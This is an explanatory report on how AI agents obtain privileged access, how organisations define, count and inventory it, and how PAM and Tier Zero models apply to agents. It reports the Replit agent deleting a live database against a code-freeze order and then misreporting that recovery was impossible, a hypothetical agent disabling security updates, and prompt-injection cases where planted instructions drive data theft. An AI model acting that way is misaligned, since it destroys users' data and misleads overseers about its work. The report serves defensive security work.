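# Privileged access held by AI agents: defining it, listing it, measuring it and watching its use

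## How AI agents get access to an organisation's systems

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists managing calendars, drafting policy documents, analysing security data and deploying software among the likely uses inside a business. All of these jobs require access to systems that hold an organisation's mail, files or code. Some of that access is privileged, meaning powerful enough to need stricter control than ordinary access, although specialists disagree about which access qualifies.

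*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six national cyber security agencies, says that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. It advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. To follow this advice, an organisation needs to know what access an agent has, which depends on how the agent got it.

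### The basic terms

An office manager might ask an agent to collect the month's supplier invoices from a mailbox and enter them in the payments spreadsheet. The agent consists of a language model and a runtime, an ordinary program that passes text to the model and acts on the model's output. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A *tool* is a program with a defined set of inputs that does something for the agent, such as searching a mailbox or filling in a spreadsheet row. One request to a tool is a *tool call*.

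An *identity* is the account or identifier that represents a person, program or agent in a system. A person, program or agent acts under an identity by presenting a *credential*, such as a password, key or token. A *token* is a piece of data that a login service issues and other systems accept, often for a limited time, as evidence of what its holder may do. A *permission* is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading the office manager's mailbox. Administrators commonly bundle permissions into a *role*, such as "accounts clerk", and assign it to everyone who does that work. A *service account* is an identity made for a program rather than a person. The program that backs up the payments spreadsheet every night probably runs under one.

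*Least privilege* is the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox and write to one spreadsheet, so it should not be able to send mail or open the payroll. *Standing access* is access that stays in place between tasks, as when the agent keeps its permission to read the mailbox until the next invoices arrive a month later. Designers often grant too many permissions at the outset. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

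### One tool call, from request to resource

The office manager's message reaches the runtime through a gateway, such as a chat application, where the first check is whether this person may use the agent at all. The runtime then combines the request, the agent's general instructions, relevant history and descriptions of the available tools into one long text, which it passes to the model. The model's output names a tool and its inputs, for instance a mailbox search for the word "invoice". The runtime reads this output, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the text back to the model. According to Pirch and colleagues, this loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

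Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which providers describe their tools and agents request them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) divides access control among three programs. The client, on the agent's side, makes requests on behalf of whoever owns the resource. An authorisation server interacts with the user where necessary and issues a token. The MCP server, which provides the tool, accepts the token and answers the request. This follows OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. In the example, the office manager agrees once that the agent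 may read mail, and the client presents the resulting token with each search.

Two checks can then take place. Authentication establishes which identity is making the request, and authorisation decides whether that identity may make it. A request with a valid token can pass both checks even when the search has nothing to do with invoices, because no step compares the tool call with what the office manager wanted. OAuth tokens carry scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation they allow. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" does not specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients.

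Other gaps depend on how a team has set up the system. Some systems check permissions only at start-up, so later calls rely on an approval that may be out of date. A tool server may also use one powerful account for all its users, so the mail service cannot distinguish the office manager's requests from those of an intern who has no right to see the mailbox. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An instruction forbidding the agent to open the payroll is also no substitute for a permission check. According to Pirch and colleagues, such instructions work only through the model, and later text can override them.

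The Model Context Protocol does not close these gaps by itself, because authorisation is optional. Under the protocol, a tool server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates with it directly should skip the token procedure and take its credentials from its environment, meaning the keys and settings already on the machine. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, confirms that this is still the case in the July 2026 revision.

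### Four routes to access

In most of these arrangements, the mail service checks a credential, and an investigator's ability to find out later who acted depends heavily on whose credential it was. Teams usually supply the credential in one of four ways, and often combine them, for example by using a long-lived key to open a service account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo wrote in August 2026 after public comment on the concept paper, treats most of these practices as old problems returning. Shared credentials, static keys, broad permissions and programs running under a person's local account were all security problems well before anyone deployed an agent.

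The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. An office manager might type a password into the agent's settings, or install the agent on a laptop where it runs under the manager's user account and can open whatever the manager can open. This avoids creating a new identity for the agent, and many developers prefer to work locally anyway. However, the log records everything the agent does under the manager's name, so an investigator who finds a deleted folder cannot tell whether the manager deleted it, ordered the deletion or knew nothing about it. The log therefore lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which is proof of who performed an action, strong enough that the person cannot credibly deny it. Financial transactions and the sharing of health records depend on it. An agent may also acquire a login during a task, because MCP includes a feature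 for requesting further input from the user. The protocol warns against using that feature for sensitive information, but the NIST post notes that it could still collect passwords.

A team that wants an agent to run independently of any one employee may reuse a service account, because it already has the access the agent needs and no one has to approve a new account. The log then shows every program and agent that shares the account as a single actor. The account also needs all the permissions its various users require, so each agent can do more than its own task requires. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), a draft NIST guide, describes similar problems when people share accounts. In one scenario, a marketing manager posts a damaging report from the company's Twitter account, knowing that at least four colleagues have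 used the password. In another, an investigator has to search logs and interview several administrators to find out who changed a directory. Interviewing agents is of little use, so unless the logs distinguish between them, it may be impossible to tell which agent made a change.

Developers tend to use a long-lived API key for a prototype. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service that other programs use, and an API key is a secret string that the service accepts from any program presenting it. The developer pastes the key into the agent's configuration file. The service cannot distinguish the agent from a colleague who copied the file or from a thief, and such keys often give access to everything the service offers. The NIST post describes keys left unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and observes that teams running short-lived agents do not always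 give them equally short-lived credentials. Safer substitutes include tokens that expire quickly, work with only one service, and require the holder to prove possession of a separate cryptographic key, so that a stolen token is of little use alone. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

The remaining route is to give the agent its own identity, with a credential that no other program uses and permissions chosen for its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, along with a registry of agents that staff periodically compare with the agents actually running. The organisation can then see which agent acted and cut it off without locking out a person or stopping an unrelated program. This route also takes more work, because someone has to register the agent, answer for it and eventually retire it.

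A separate identity does not, however, show who the agent acted for. If forty employees use the invoice agent, a log entry under its name does not show which of them made the request. The NIST post therefore calls for binding each agent's identifier and permissions to the user or system operating it. That link is easily lost when one agent passes part of a task to another. Surapani and colleagues describe sub-agents that call a tool with a credential that identifies the runtime but not the user. In October 2026 NIST published ten tenets for agent identity, under which every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

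An agent with its own identity can also hold far too much access. Moving to modern tokens does not fix this, as the NIST post acknowledges, because roles remain broad and identities accumulate permissions that nobody removes. Agents are likely to make the problem worse, because an agent given a vague instruction can try many approaches faster than any employee could, and may use tools or data that its designers never expected it to use.

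The argument that these problems are old is convincing for shared credentials and static keys, because the failures are familiar and existing standards address them. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. An administrator can restrict a backup program to the files it copies because its task never varies, but an agent selects its operations while it runs. Booth and colleagues pose to their readers the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Fisher is an author of both documents, so the difference between them reflects the limits of established practice more than a disagreement.

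### What privileged access management assumes

Organisations faced a version of this problem with the people who run their computers. A systems administrator has to be able to create accounts, reconfigure servers and change databases, and can do great damage through malice or by mistake. Privileged access management (PAM) is the policies and technologies that organisations use to control and watch these powerful accounts. Each organisation decides which of its accounts are privileged; "We don't dictate what is considered privileged," Waltermire told BizTech (2018).

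Waltermire and colleagues built several PAM systems in a laboratory from commercial products. In one of them, the administrator opens a web page and enters a username, a password and a one-time passcode from a phone. The system checks these, lists only the machines that policy allows the administrator to use, and opens a relayed connection to the one chosen. A vault stores the password for that machine, which the administrator need not see, and PAM products can change it after every session. The general design gives a four-hour session limit as an example of a policy. The system logs activity and can record the whole session so that a manager can review the commands afterwards. Several people may still share one administrator account, but the system records who is using it.

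This design is meant for a person at a keyboard. An agent working alone has no phone to read a passcode from, so a team must either exempt it, perhaps by issuing a static key, or have a person approve the login. People who see too many of these requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The design is also meant for work at human speed. Software can do far more in four hours than an administrator typing commands, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring.

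The list of permitted machines relies on a job's needs staying the same, as a directory administrator's usually do. An agent's needs change with each request and with what it reads while working, and its access can grow without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments.

Much of PAM is still useful for AI agents. The 2018 guide already counted service accounts among privileged accounts, and vaults, automatic password changes and the discovery of new privileged accounts work whether or not the user is human. The problem is relying on a strict check at login and a review afterwards, because an agent makes the important choices in between. Surapani and colleagues propose deciding on access at each tool call and granting authority only for that action, though they count enforcement at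 that moment among the main unsolved problems.

### How access turns into harm

An agent can make a mistake, such as deleting an entire dataset while following a loosely worded instruction. An outsider can also plant instructions in content the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, a phishing email can cause an agent that monitors mail to download malware. Someone who steals an agent's key or token can act under its identity without using the agent. An agent can also pursue its goal in a way nobody approved. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent disables security updates because restarting the system would reduce uptime.

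## Deciding what counts as privileged access

Few administrators would dispute that an agent has privileged access if it can change a server's settings to disable security updates. It is less clear whether an agent that can read every mailbox in the company but change nothing has privileged access. An organisation has to settle such cases before counting its privileged agents, because the total depends on them. Security specialists use four main kinds of definition, based on the functions an identity may perform, the assets it controls, the class of its actions, or the combination of things it can reach.

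### Functions that ordinary users lack

NIST defines a *privileged user* as a user authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform "security-relevant functions that ordinary users are not authorized to ...". This definition appears, with small variations, in SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, and in SP 800-171, which covers contractors that hold sensitive government information.

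This definition fits any system, so a hospital can apply it to the software that runs its drug cabinets without waiting for the manufacturer to publish a list of powerful roles. But "security-relevant" and "ordinary" are open to interpretation, so two careful people can examine the same agent and disagree about whether its access is privileged.

It is also unclear whether an agent is a "user". NIST SP 800-53 defines the term to include a system process acting on behalf of an individual. That describes the invoice agent well enough when the office manager starts it, but it fits less well for an agent that starts by itself every night. One of NIST's guides to managing cryptographic keys defines a user as a human.

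SP 800-50r1, NIST's guide to security training, uses a narrower term, *privileged access account holder*. These account holders need additional training and must sign an acceptable use policy. An agent can't meaningfully do either, so a team that copies this wording into its own policy leaves agents out, perhaps without noticing. The team could fix this by requiring the person responsible for the agent to complete the training and sign the policy.

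The word "privilege" is similarly ambiguous. As NIST uses it, it can mean any right to use a restricted resource, which the invoice agent has if it can read even one mailbox. It can also mean a special authorisation for security-relevant operations, which the invoice agent lacks. A vendor that reports how many agents "have privileges" may mean either.

### Control over identities

Most large organisations keep their accounts in a directory, a database of users, computers and groups that also checks logins. Microsoft sells Active Directory for a company's own network and Entra ID for cloud services. Someone who controls the directory can act as anyone in it, so Microsoft named the accounts and machines with that power Tier Zero.

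SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero — Part 1* (2023) quotes Microsoft's original definition of Tier Zero, which starts with "Direct Control of enterprise identities" and then includes accounts, groups and other assets with "direct or indirect administrative control" of the directory or the servers that run it, "and all the assets in it". SpecterOps, a company that maps how intruders move through networks, objects that the definition shifts from direct to indirect control without explaining either. The definition also leaves unclear how to treat an account that controls every asset except one.

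SpecterOps defines Tier Zero as "a set of assets in control of enterprise identities and their security dependencies". Control means any relationship that can help someone compromise an asset or stop it working. A security dependency is a component that an asset's security relies on.

Control can be direct, as when an account has the right to add members to a group. It can pass along a chain, so that an account controlling a server also controls whatever that server controls. It can also be implicit, with no permission recorded anywhere. For example, a laptop controls the account of the person logged in to it, because it holds that person's credentials in memory. Many companies install security software that lets analysts run commands remotely on any machine. If it runs on a login server, everyone who can operate the software also controls that server, including any agent with access to the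 software's console.

This definition suits defenders because it matches how intruders work. *When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026) describes a case from Microsoft's incident response team in which an intruder went from a helpdesk computer to controlling the whole domain in under four hours. The team often finds that a misconfigured PAM system, bought to protect Tier Zero, has become a quick way into it.

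SpecterOps' *TierZeroTable* (2023) applies the definition to individual assets and labels each "yes", "no" or "it depends". "It depends" means that the asset belongs to Tier Zero in some legitimate configurations but not in others. Separate columns record whether a publicly known attack works with default settings or needs a common misconfiguration, and whether it leads to takeover or only to disruption. One Active Directory group qualifies although there is no known way to use it to take over the domain, partly because removing its members would stop the login servers from copying data to each other. Another group does not qualify because its members can write new security policies but cannot apply them to anything.

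Some rules are deliberately too broad. *What is Tier Zero — Part 2* (SpecterOps, 2023) includes a directory folder in Tier Zero if anything inside it belongs there, even when controlling the folder gives no control over its contents. The conditions for a successful attack are hard to remember, and SpecterOps prefers some false alarms to missing a route to attack.

The definition is about identities, however, and an organisation can be seriously harmed without losing control of any. A database of medical records, for example, falls outside Tier Zero unless someone could use it to reach the directory.

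### Classes of action

Cloud providers already sort permissions by what they allow. Amazon Web Services (AWS) assigns every action to one of five access levels: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. GitHub, where many companies keep their software, has five repository roles, from least to most access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests using such classes to compare the authority that different agent actions require.

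Sorting permissions by class is attractive because it is fast. NetSPI's *Modern Adventures in Azure Privilege Escalation* counts 897 built-in roles and 22,018 permissions in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, as of June 2026. No team will reason through them all, but a program can sort the permissions in seconds, and two people using the same list will get the same answer.

The classes don't take into account what the action is performed on. Reading a canteen menu and reading a patient's file are both reads, which is why Parkinson and colleagues handle confidentiality separately. An action in a low class can also confer a good deal of power. Tagging, for example, attaches labels to resources. If an organisation uses those labels to decide who may open a resource, anyone who can change them can grant access.

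Microsoft's label for Entra ID permissions is a variation on this approach. Microsoft marks a permission as privileged if its holder could use it to delegate management of the directory, change credentials or login policies, or access restricted data. A role with at least one such permission is a privileged role. Because it includes access to restricted data, the label covers some of what the AWS levels leave out. Microsoft applies the label more broadly in Azure, where customers rent servers and storage. *Azure built-in roles for Privileged* includes Contributor, a role that can manage every resource but cannot assign roles to anyone.

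### Dangerous combinations

Only one of the four kinds of definition was designed for AI agents. In 2025 Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Later that year Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

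A prompt injection can steal data only if the attacker can get an instruction in front of the model, the model can reach something worth stealing, and the agent has a way to send it out. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack that met all three conditions, in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. The user's token allowed every tool call in that attack.

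If an agent reads the payroll in the morning and loses the permission at noon, the figures may still be in its context when it opens an outsider's email at one o'clock. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep each property attached to the session until someone discards the context, even if the agent has already given up the permission.

The rule reveals risks that a list of individual permissions would miss. Data theft by prompt injection requires all three properties, but an agent with only one or two of them can still do harm in other ways.

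### Five agents put to the test

The verdicts below come from applying each definition, as worded, to five imaginary agents. AWS and GitHub rank actions but don't say which levels are privileged, so only the top level of each ranking is treated as privileged here.

| What the agent can do | Function (NIST) | Control (SpecterOps) | Class of action (AWS, GitHub) | Combination (Rule of Two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
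| Read every mailbox | Unclear | Depends on what the mail contains | No, it only reads | Yes, if it can also send mail or open web pages |
| Reset passwords | Yes | Yes for administrators' passwords, otherwise arguable | No, it writes | Yes, if outsiders can send it requests and it sees private data |
| Edit the deployment pipeline | Depends on who else may | Depends on what the pipeline can change | No, it writes | Yes, if it reads outsiders' code and can see secrets |
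| Only approve other people's access requests | Yes | Yes, if the requests include powerful roles | Yes, judged by its effect | Usually no, as it sees little private data |
| Delete production data | Unclear | No, unless identity systems rely on the data | No on AWS; yes for a whole GitHub repository | No, if all its input is trusted |

The mailbox agent's row has no unconditional "yes", although a leak of every employee's mail could ruin a company. Under NIST's wording, the answer depends on whether reading is a security-relevant function. Under SpecterOps' wording, it matters whether administrators receive password-reset links by email, because an agent that can read such a link may be able to help someone take over an account. Microsoft's label would more easily cover the agent, because Microsoft applies it to Global Reader, a role that can see everything the most powerful administrator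 can but change none of it.

Whether the password agent's access is privileged depends on whose passwords it can reset. Entra ID's Helpdesk Administrator can reset the passwords of ordinary users and other helpdesk administrators, while a Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset anyone's. An ordinary employee's account is also an enterprise identity, so a literal reading of SpecterOps' definition would include both roles. But when SpecterOps explains its decisions, it generally applies the narrower test of whether a role can affect an asset already in Tier Zero.

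A deployment pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns developers' code into running software. Editing it usually takes only write access. In a company where every developer can edit the pipeline, doing so is not privileged under NIST's definition, because it is an ordinary action there. But the pipeline may hold credentials for every live server, and if it does, anyone who edits it can use them.

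Classifications by data and by action differ most for the approval agent. It cannot open a mailbox or change a server, so an investigator who lists only the data each agent can open would put it near the bottom. But it can give somebody else access to mailboxes and servers. Its tool call may only mark a request as approved, and a different program then changes the permissions. A classification by action has to include that change, or the agent will appear only to edit a form.

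In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing during a code freeze. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin, incorrectly, that recovery was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

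Most of the definitions would not have flagged the access that Lemkin's agent had. The agent had no control over identities, so it was outside Tier Zero. AWS classes deletion as a form of writing, one level below its highest level of access. Nobody had planted an instruction, and the agent complied with the Rule of Two because it had sensitive data and could change things but received no untrusted input. NIST's definition would cover the case only if destroying data is a security-relevant function, which many specialists would accept because they regard keeping data available as part of security. An organisation that wants this kind of access to count as privileged should say so in its definition, as Microsoft in effect does by listing Contributor.

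### Why organisations disagree

Under NIST's definition, whether access is privileged depends on what other users can do. If a company lets all its staff install software, installing software stops being privileged, although it is no safer than before. AI agents could make this happen more widely. Palo Alto Networks' product page *Identity security for the AI enterprise* states that all identities now need broad privileges. If companies acted on that, powerful access would become ordinary and hardly anyone would meet the definition.

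Definitions based on control have no obvious stopping point. An agent may control an account that controls a server that stores an administrator's password. Before anyone traces such chains, someone has to decide how long a chain can be and still count. In its guidance for GitHub, SpecterOps treats any path that reaches a Tier Zero asset as critical, however many steps it takes. This rule is consistent, but in a badly configured network it may classify much of the staff as privileged.

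The value of the data also matters. Write access to a test database and write access to the payroll may be the same permission. A central security team working from a list of permissions cannot always tell them apart, but the payroll department can do so immediately.

Teams also answer for different losses. Directory administrators worry about takeover, database administrators about destruction, and privacy officers about disclosure. In *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID*, a guide by the security consultancy TrustedSec, Owens, Rowland and colleagues (2025) describe debating whether the Exchange Administrator, who runs a company's email, belonged in their top tier. They accepted that email fraud can be enormously expensive, but chose the middle tier because the role does not by itself control the directory. A finance team responsible for fraud losses might have chosen the top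 tier.

Many organisations apply the word "privileged" only to people. *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), from the security vendor CyberArk, reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. Of the respondents, 88% said their organisation's definition of a privileged user covered only humans, while 42% of machine identities (those of programs and devices) had privileged or sensitive access.

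The 42% figure is hard to interpret, partly because "privileged or sensitive" is a broad category. It might include a program that can read a customer list but cannot change anything. Also, if most respondents' organisations do not use the word "privileged" for machines, it is unclear what standard respondents applied when they estimated how many machines had such access.

The next edition does not repeat the question. Palo Alto Networks has since taken over CyberArk, and Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,930 decision-makers for Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) in March and April 2026. Respondents chose the statement closest to their organisation's definition of a "privileged identity":

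- 39% chose only IT administrators, or their equivalents, with the highest levels of access.
- 23% chose any human with access to sensitive data.
- 22% chose developers with access to privileged and sensitive data.
- 15% chose any machine identity with access to sensitive data.
- 1% chose none of these.

The three statements about people add up to 84%, but this total is not comparable with the earlier 88%. Respondents could pick only one statement, and none covered both people and machines, so an organisation with a sensible definition that included both had no accurate answer to give. The 2026 report has no direct equivalent of the 42% figure either. Its figures of 40% for machine identities and 40% for AI agents are the shares with access to "organizational data", which is a different measure.

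Together, the surveys make it likely that definitions written for people are common, but they cannot show whether that is changing. About 86% of the 2026 respondents were executives or senior managers, who may not know the exact wording their administrators use. But if the survey's averages are even roughly right, machine identities far outnumber human ones, with 109 for every human, 79 of them AI agents.

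### One set of roles, several lists

SpecterOps and Microsoft have both classified some of the same Entra ID roles, so we can count how often they differ. The documentation for BloodHound, a SpecterOps product that maps routes through a network, explains its classification of eight roles. The table compares these classifications with Microsoft's "PRIVILEGED" label as of March 2026 and with the three tiers that Owens and colleagues use, where tier 0 is the most powerful.

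| Entra ID role | SpecterOps: Tier Zero? | Microsoft label | Owens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Administrator | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Privileged Role Administrator | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Privileged Authentication Administrator | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Partner Tier2 Support | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Security Administrator | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Application Administrator | Yes, if any application is in Tier Zero | Yes | 0 |
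| Intune Administrator | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Knowledge Administrator | Depends on how the organisation uses groups | No | 1 |

One role in eight is a mismatch, and only under certain conditions. A Knowledge Administrator manages a company's learning and information tools, but can also add members to many ordinary groups. If one of those groups has power over a login server, the Knowledge Administrator can give that power to anyone, including an agent, by adding them to the group. Microsoft's label for the role is the same for every customer, whereas SpecterOps' verdict depends on how each customer has set up its groups.

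The close agreement is partly a result of how SpecterOps built its list. SpecterOps has mostly published roles that it does place in Tier Zero, and it warns that its table is incomplete. Microsoft labels 31 roles in all, and the absence of the other 24 from the table is no evidence that SpecterOps would reject them. The count is therefore little help in judging whether Microsoft applies its label too broadly.

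Two sound analyses can place the same role in different tiers, as they do with the Intune Administrator. Intune is Microsoft's tool for managing laptops and phones, and its administrator can run scripts on them. SpecterOps points out that some of those laptops may belong to the most powerful administrators. Owens and colleagues put the role one tier lower because they assume customers follow their advice to manage such machines outside Intune. They add that an organisation that manages them in Intune may have to move the role to a different tier.

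Microsoft's lists of privileged roles differ. In November 2025 Owens and colleagues found 28 roles labelled "privileged", 16 administrator roles whose holders had to pass an extra login check at every sign-in under the default settings, and 14 roles that a further policy described as "highly privileged". The three lists contained 33 different roles in total. Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator were on the second and third lists but lacked the "privileged" label.

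The set of roles labelled as privileged also changes over time. Metcalf (2025) recorded 26 labelled roles in April 2024, compared with 28 in November 2025 and 31 in March 2026. The latest three additions include AI Administrator and Agent ID Administrator. An Agent ID Administrator can create, disable and delete agent identities. One directory synchronisation role had the label in 2024 but has since lost it.

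These changes affect anyone who relies on the label. Tenable's *Privileged Entity Definitions*, which governs what one security product reports, uses Microsoft's label for Entra ID and its own list of groups for Active Directory. That list includes three groups that SpecterOps considered and rejected. A company that switches products could see its number of privileged accounts change even if no permissions changed.

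### Writing a definition that people can test

An organisation does not have to settle these arguments for everybody else. It needs wording that two of its own staff can apply to the same agent and get the same answer. A sensible place to begin is with the losses it cares about, written as things an identity can do. For instance, it might decide that an identity has privileged access if it can do any of the following:

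- change another identity's credentials or permissions
- read restricted records about more than 100 people
- delete or alter live data that staff could not restore within a day
- change or switch off a security control or a log

The numbers are examples, and a clinic might choose ten people where a retailer chose ten thousand. The word "identity" should explicitly cover people, programs and agents. The test should also apply to an agent's *effective access*, meaning everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other accounts, tools and agents. The approval agent then meets the first condition, even though another program makes the change. The pipeline agent meets every condition that the pipeline's own credentials meet.

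The next step is to name specific systems. The University of Texas at Austin's *Permission Tier Model* repeats Microsoft's general wording, then lists the Tier 0 assets on campus, including the domain administrators, the Office 365 global administrators and the server that manages the university's computers. A new employee can check an agent against that list without first learning the theory.

SpecterOps recommends building the list in two phases. Staff begin with systems that almost always qualify, such as the servers that issue digital certificates and any privileged access management (PAM) system. They then look for whatever can run commands on those systems, which takes longer and usually turns up more. Vendors' labels are useful as a minimum, but they should not be the whole definition because vendors can change them at any time.

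The definition also has to say how far indirect control extends. One workable rule uses SpecterOps' distinction between attacks that work by default and attacks that need a misconfiguration. An agent could count as privileged if it has a route to privileged access in the network as configured today. Routes that would open only after a plausible mistake could go on a separate list for review. Agents also need to be checked against the Rule of Two for each session rather than each permission.

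To test the definition, two people who know the systems should separately classify about twenty of the organisation's real agents, then compare results. Where they differ, the wording is probably at fault. The five agents above are worth including because they fall near the boundaries. Some conditions also need a practical trial. A team that has never tried to restore its database does not know whether it could do so within a day, and Lemkin's own agent had told him that a restore was impossible.

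Each version of the definition should have a date, because changing the definition changes the figures. Davis (2025), in *Getting Started with BHE — Part 2*, gives an example from BloodHound. The program reported four routes that needed attention when Tier Zero contained one group, and eight after the user added a second. The network hadn't changed, but a manager who saw only the totals might have thought that security had got worse.

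### The case for graded tiers

Some specialists think it is wrong to aim for a single line between privileged and ordinary access. Owens and colleagues appear to think an Application Developer needs less protection than a Global Administrator. Their model puts nine roles in the top tier, 37 in the middle and 15 in the bottom, with stricter controls at each higher tier. A Google Cloud white paper likewise describes its high-risk roles as those that give ultimate control of the environment or a direct path to it, and recommends completely isolating work done with those roles.

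The objection is sound for controls. Strict controls take time and money. If an organisation uses a single threshold to decide which agents get them, it will be tempted to set it too high, leaving out the mailbox agent, or too low, giving staff too many actions to approve. With tiers, it can require a person to approve every action by an agent that grants permissions, and require only weekly checks on one that reads licence records.

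Even a tiered scheme needs a line between privileged and unprivileged accounts. Owens and colleagues draw a firm one, and they count any built-in role outside their three tiers as unprivileged. Each additional tier also creates another boundary to argue over, as with Exchange and Intune. The boundaries do not always hold in practice, either. *Tier Breakers*, a talk at the TROOPERS conference, describes Entra ID roles with implicit permissions that span tiers, and some platform limitations that no configuration can fully fix.

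The two approaches work best together. An organisation can use a single low line to decide which agents go on its list of privileged identities, and tiers to decide how tightly to control each one. The line also lets it compare figures from one year to the next, provided the wording stays the same.

The controls in existing tier models will need some adapting for agents. Owens and colleagues want administrators to have a separate account without email, activate powerful roles only for a limited time, and use strong login checks. The first two controls carry over to agents fairly easily, but login checks designed for a person do not.

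An agent's tier should reflect the most powerful thing it can reach, and the Rule of Two should apply in every tier. A support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their records and sends replies might have only lowest-tier permissions, yet a stranger could email it an instruction to send back someone else's records.

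## Finding the agents and listing their permissions

An organisation can apply its definition of privileged access only to agents it knows about. Few organisations start with a complete list, and those that try to make one soon find that colleagues disagree about what counts as one agent.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose a company buys one agent product, which uses one language model, and configures it separately for sales, customer support and accounts. Each configuration has its own instructions, tools and permissions. Forty employees each run their own copy of the product in one of these configurations. Each employee gives their copy five tasks a day, and for each task the copy starts four sub-agents, which do parts of the work and stop within minutes.

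| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Model | 1 |
| Configuration | 3 |
| Running copy | 40 |
| Sub-agent started in one day | 800 |

Over a month of 20 working days the last figure reaches 16,000, although nobody has granted any new access.

The configuration is usually the best unit for an inventory, because somebody sets each one up, can explain its purpose and can change it. Counting models hides differences in access, since an accounts configuration may be able to edit payments while a sales configuration of the same model cannot. Counting running copies or sub-agents produces a list too long for anyone to review.

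A configuration can have more than one set of permissions. If every copy in the accounts department signs in under one service account, all the copies can reach the same things, but if each copy uses its user's own access, the finance director's copy may be able to open the payroll while a clerk's cannot. So the record has to list the identities that the copies use. If the product uses each of the 40 employees' own access, the company has three configurations running under 40 identities, and it should report both numbers. A sub-agent needs its own record only if it has a tool or credential that its parent lacks. Other sub-agents belong in the activity log.

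Microsoft's Entra Agent Registry similarly stores an agent's definition separately from its instances, and it lets administrators group instances into collections.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, points out that traditional identity management is designed for long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. An organisation therefore has to decide when a changed agent counts as a new one. One workable rule is to give a configuration a new version number when its model or instructions change, and to review it again when its tools, identities or permissions change.

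### Where to look

No single system lists every agent, so the search has to cover several. It makes sense to start with the systems that grant access, because they also record the permissions, and then check the places where agents run.

**Identity directories.** The directory lists accounts, their groups and, in most products, when each last signed in. It shows any agent that has its own identity, but not one that borrows a person's login or shares a service account. Account names are also a poor guide, because "svc-report2" could belong to an agent or an ordinary program. In Microsoft's products, for example, Entra Agent ID manages agents with identities in the directory, while a separate product, Agent 365, is used to discover agents across the whole organisation, according to Semperis, a directory security company.

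**Consented app tokens.** When an employee clicks "allow" to let an application read their mail, the login service records the application's name, the user and the permissions granted (scopes). Administrators can export these consents and often find outside services that the IT department did not set up. The export does not show whether an application contains an agent. A scheduling tool that an employee approved two years ago may since have added an agent that operates under the old consent. Agents that use passwords or API keys do not appear in the export.

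**Cloud roles.** Cloud platforms record which operations each role allows and which people or programs may use it. These records are the most precise source for permissions, but they often don't show which program is using the role. If six programs run on one virtual server under one role, the role's settings won't show that one of them is an agent. The settings also omit anything the agent can do outside that cloud, such as opening the customer database with a key.

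Staff can search code repositories for libraries used to build agents, calls to model providers and the instruction files that coding agents read. They can also check build systems for steps that start an agent whenever a developer proposes a change. The same search should look for exposed keys. Code is good evidence of an agent's purpose and author, but it doesn't reliably show whether the agent is running, because an abandoned experiment looks much like a live system. Agents that staff build by filling in web forms may leave no code.

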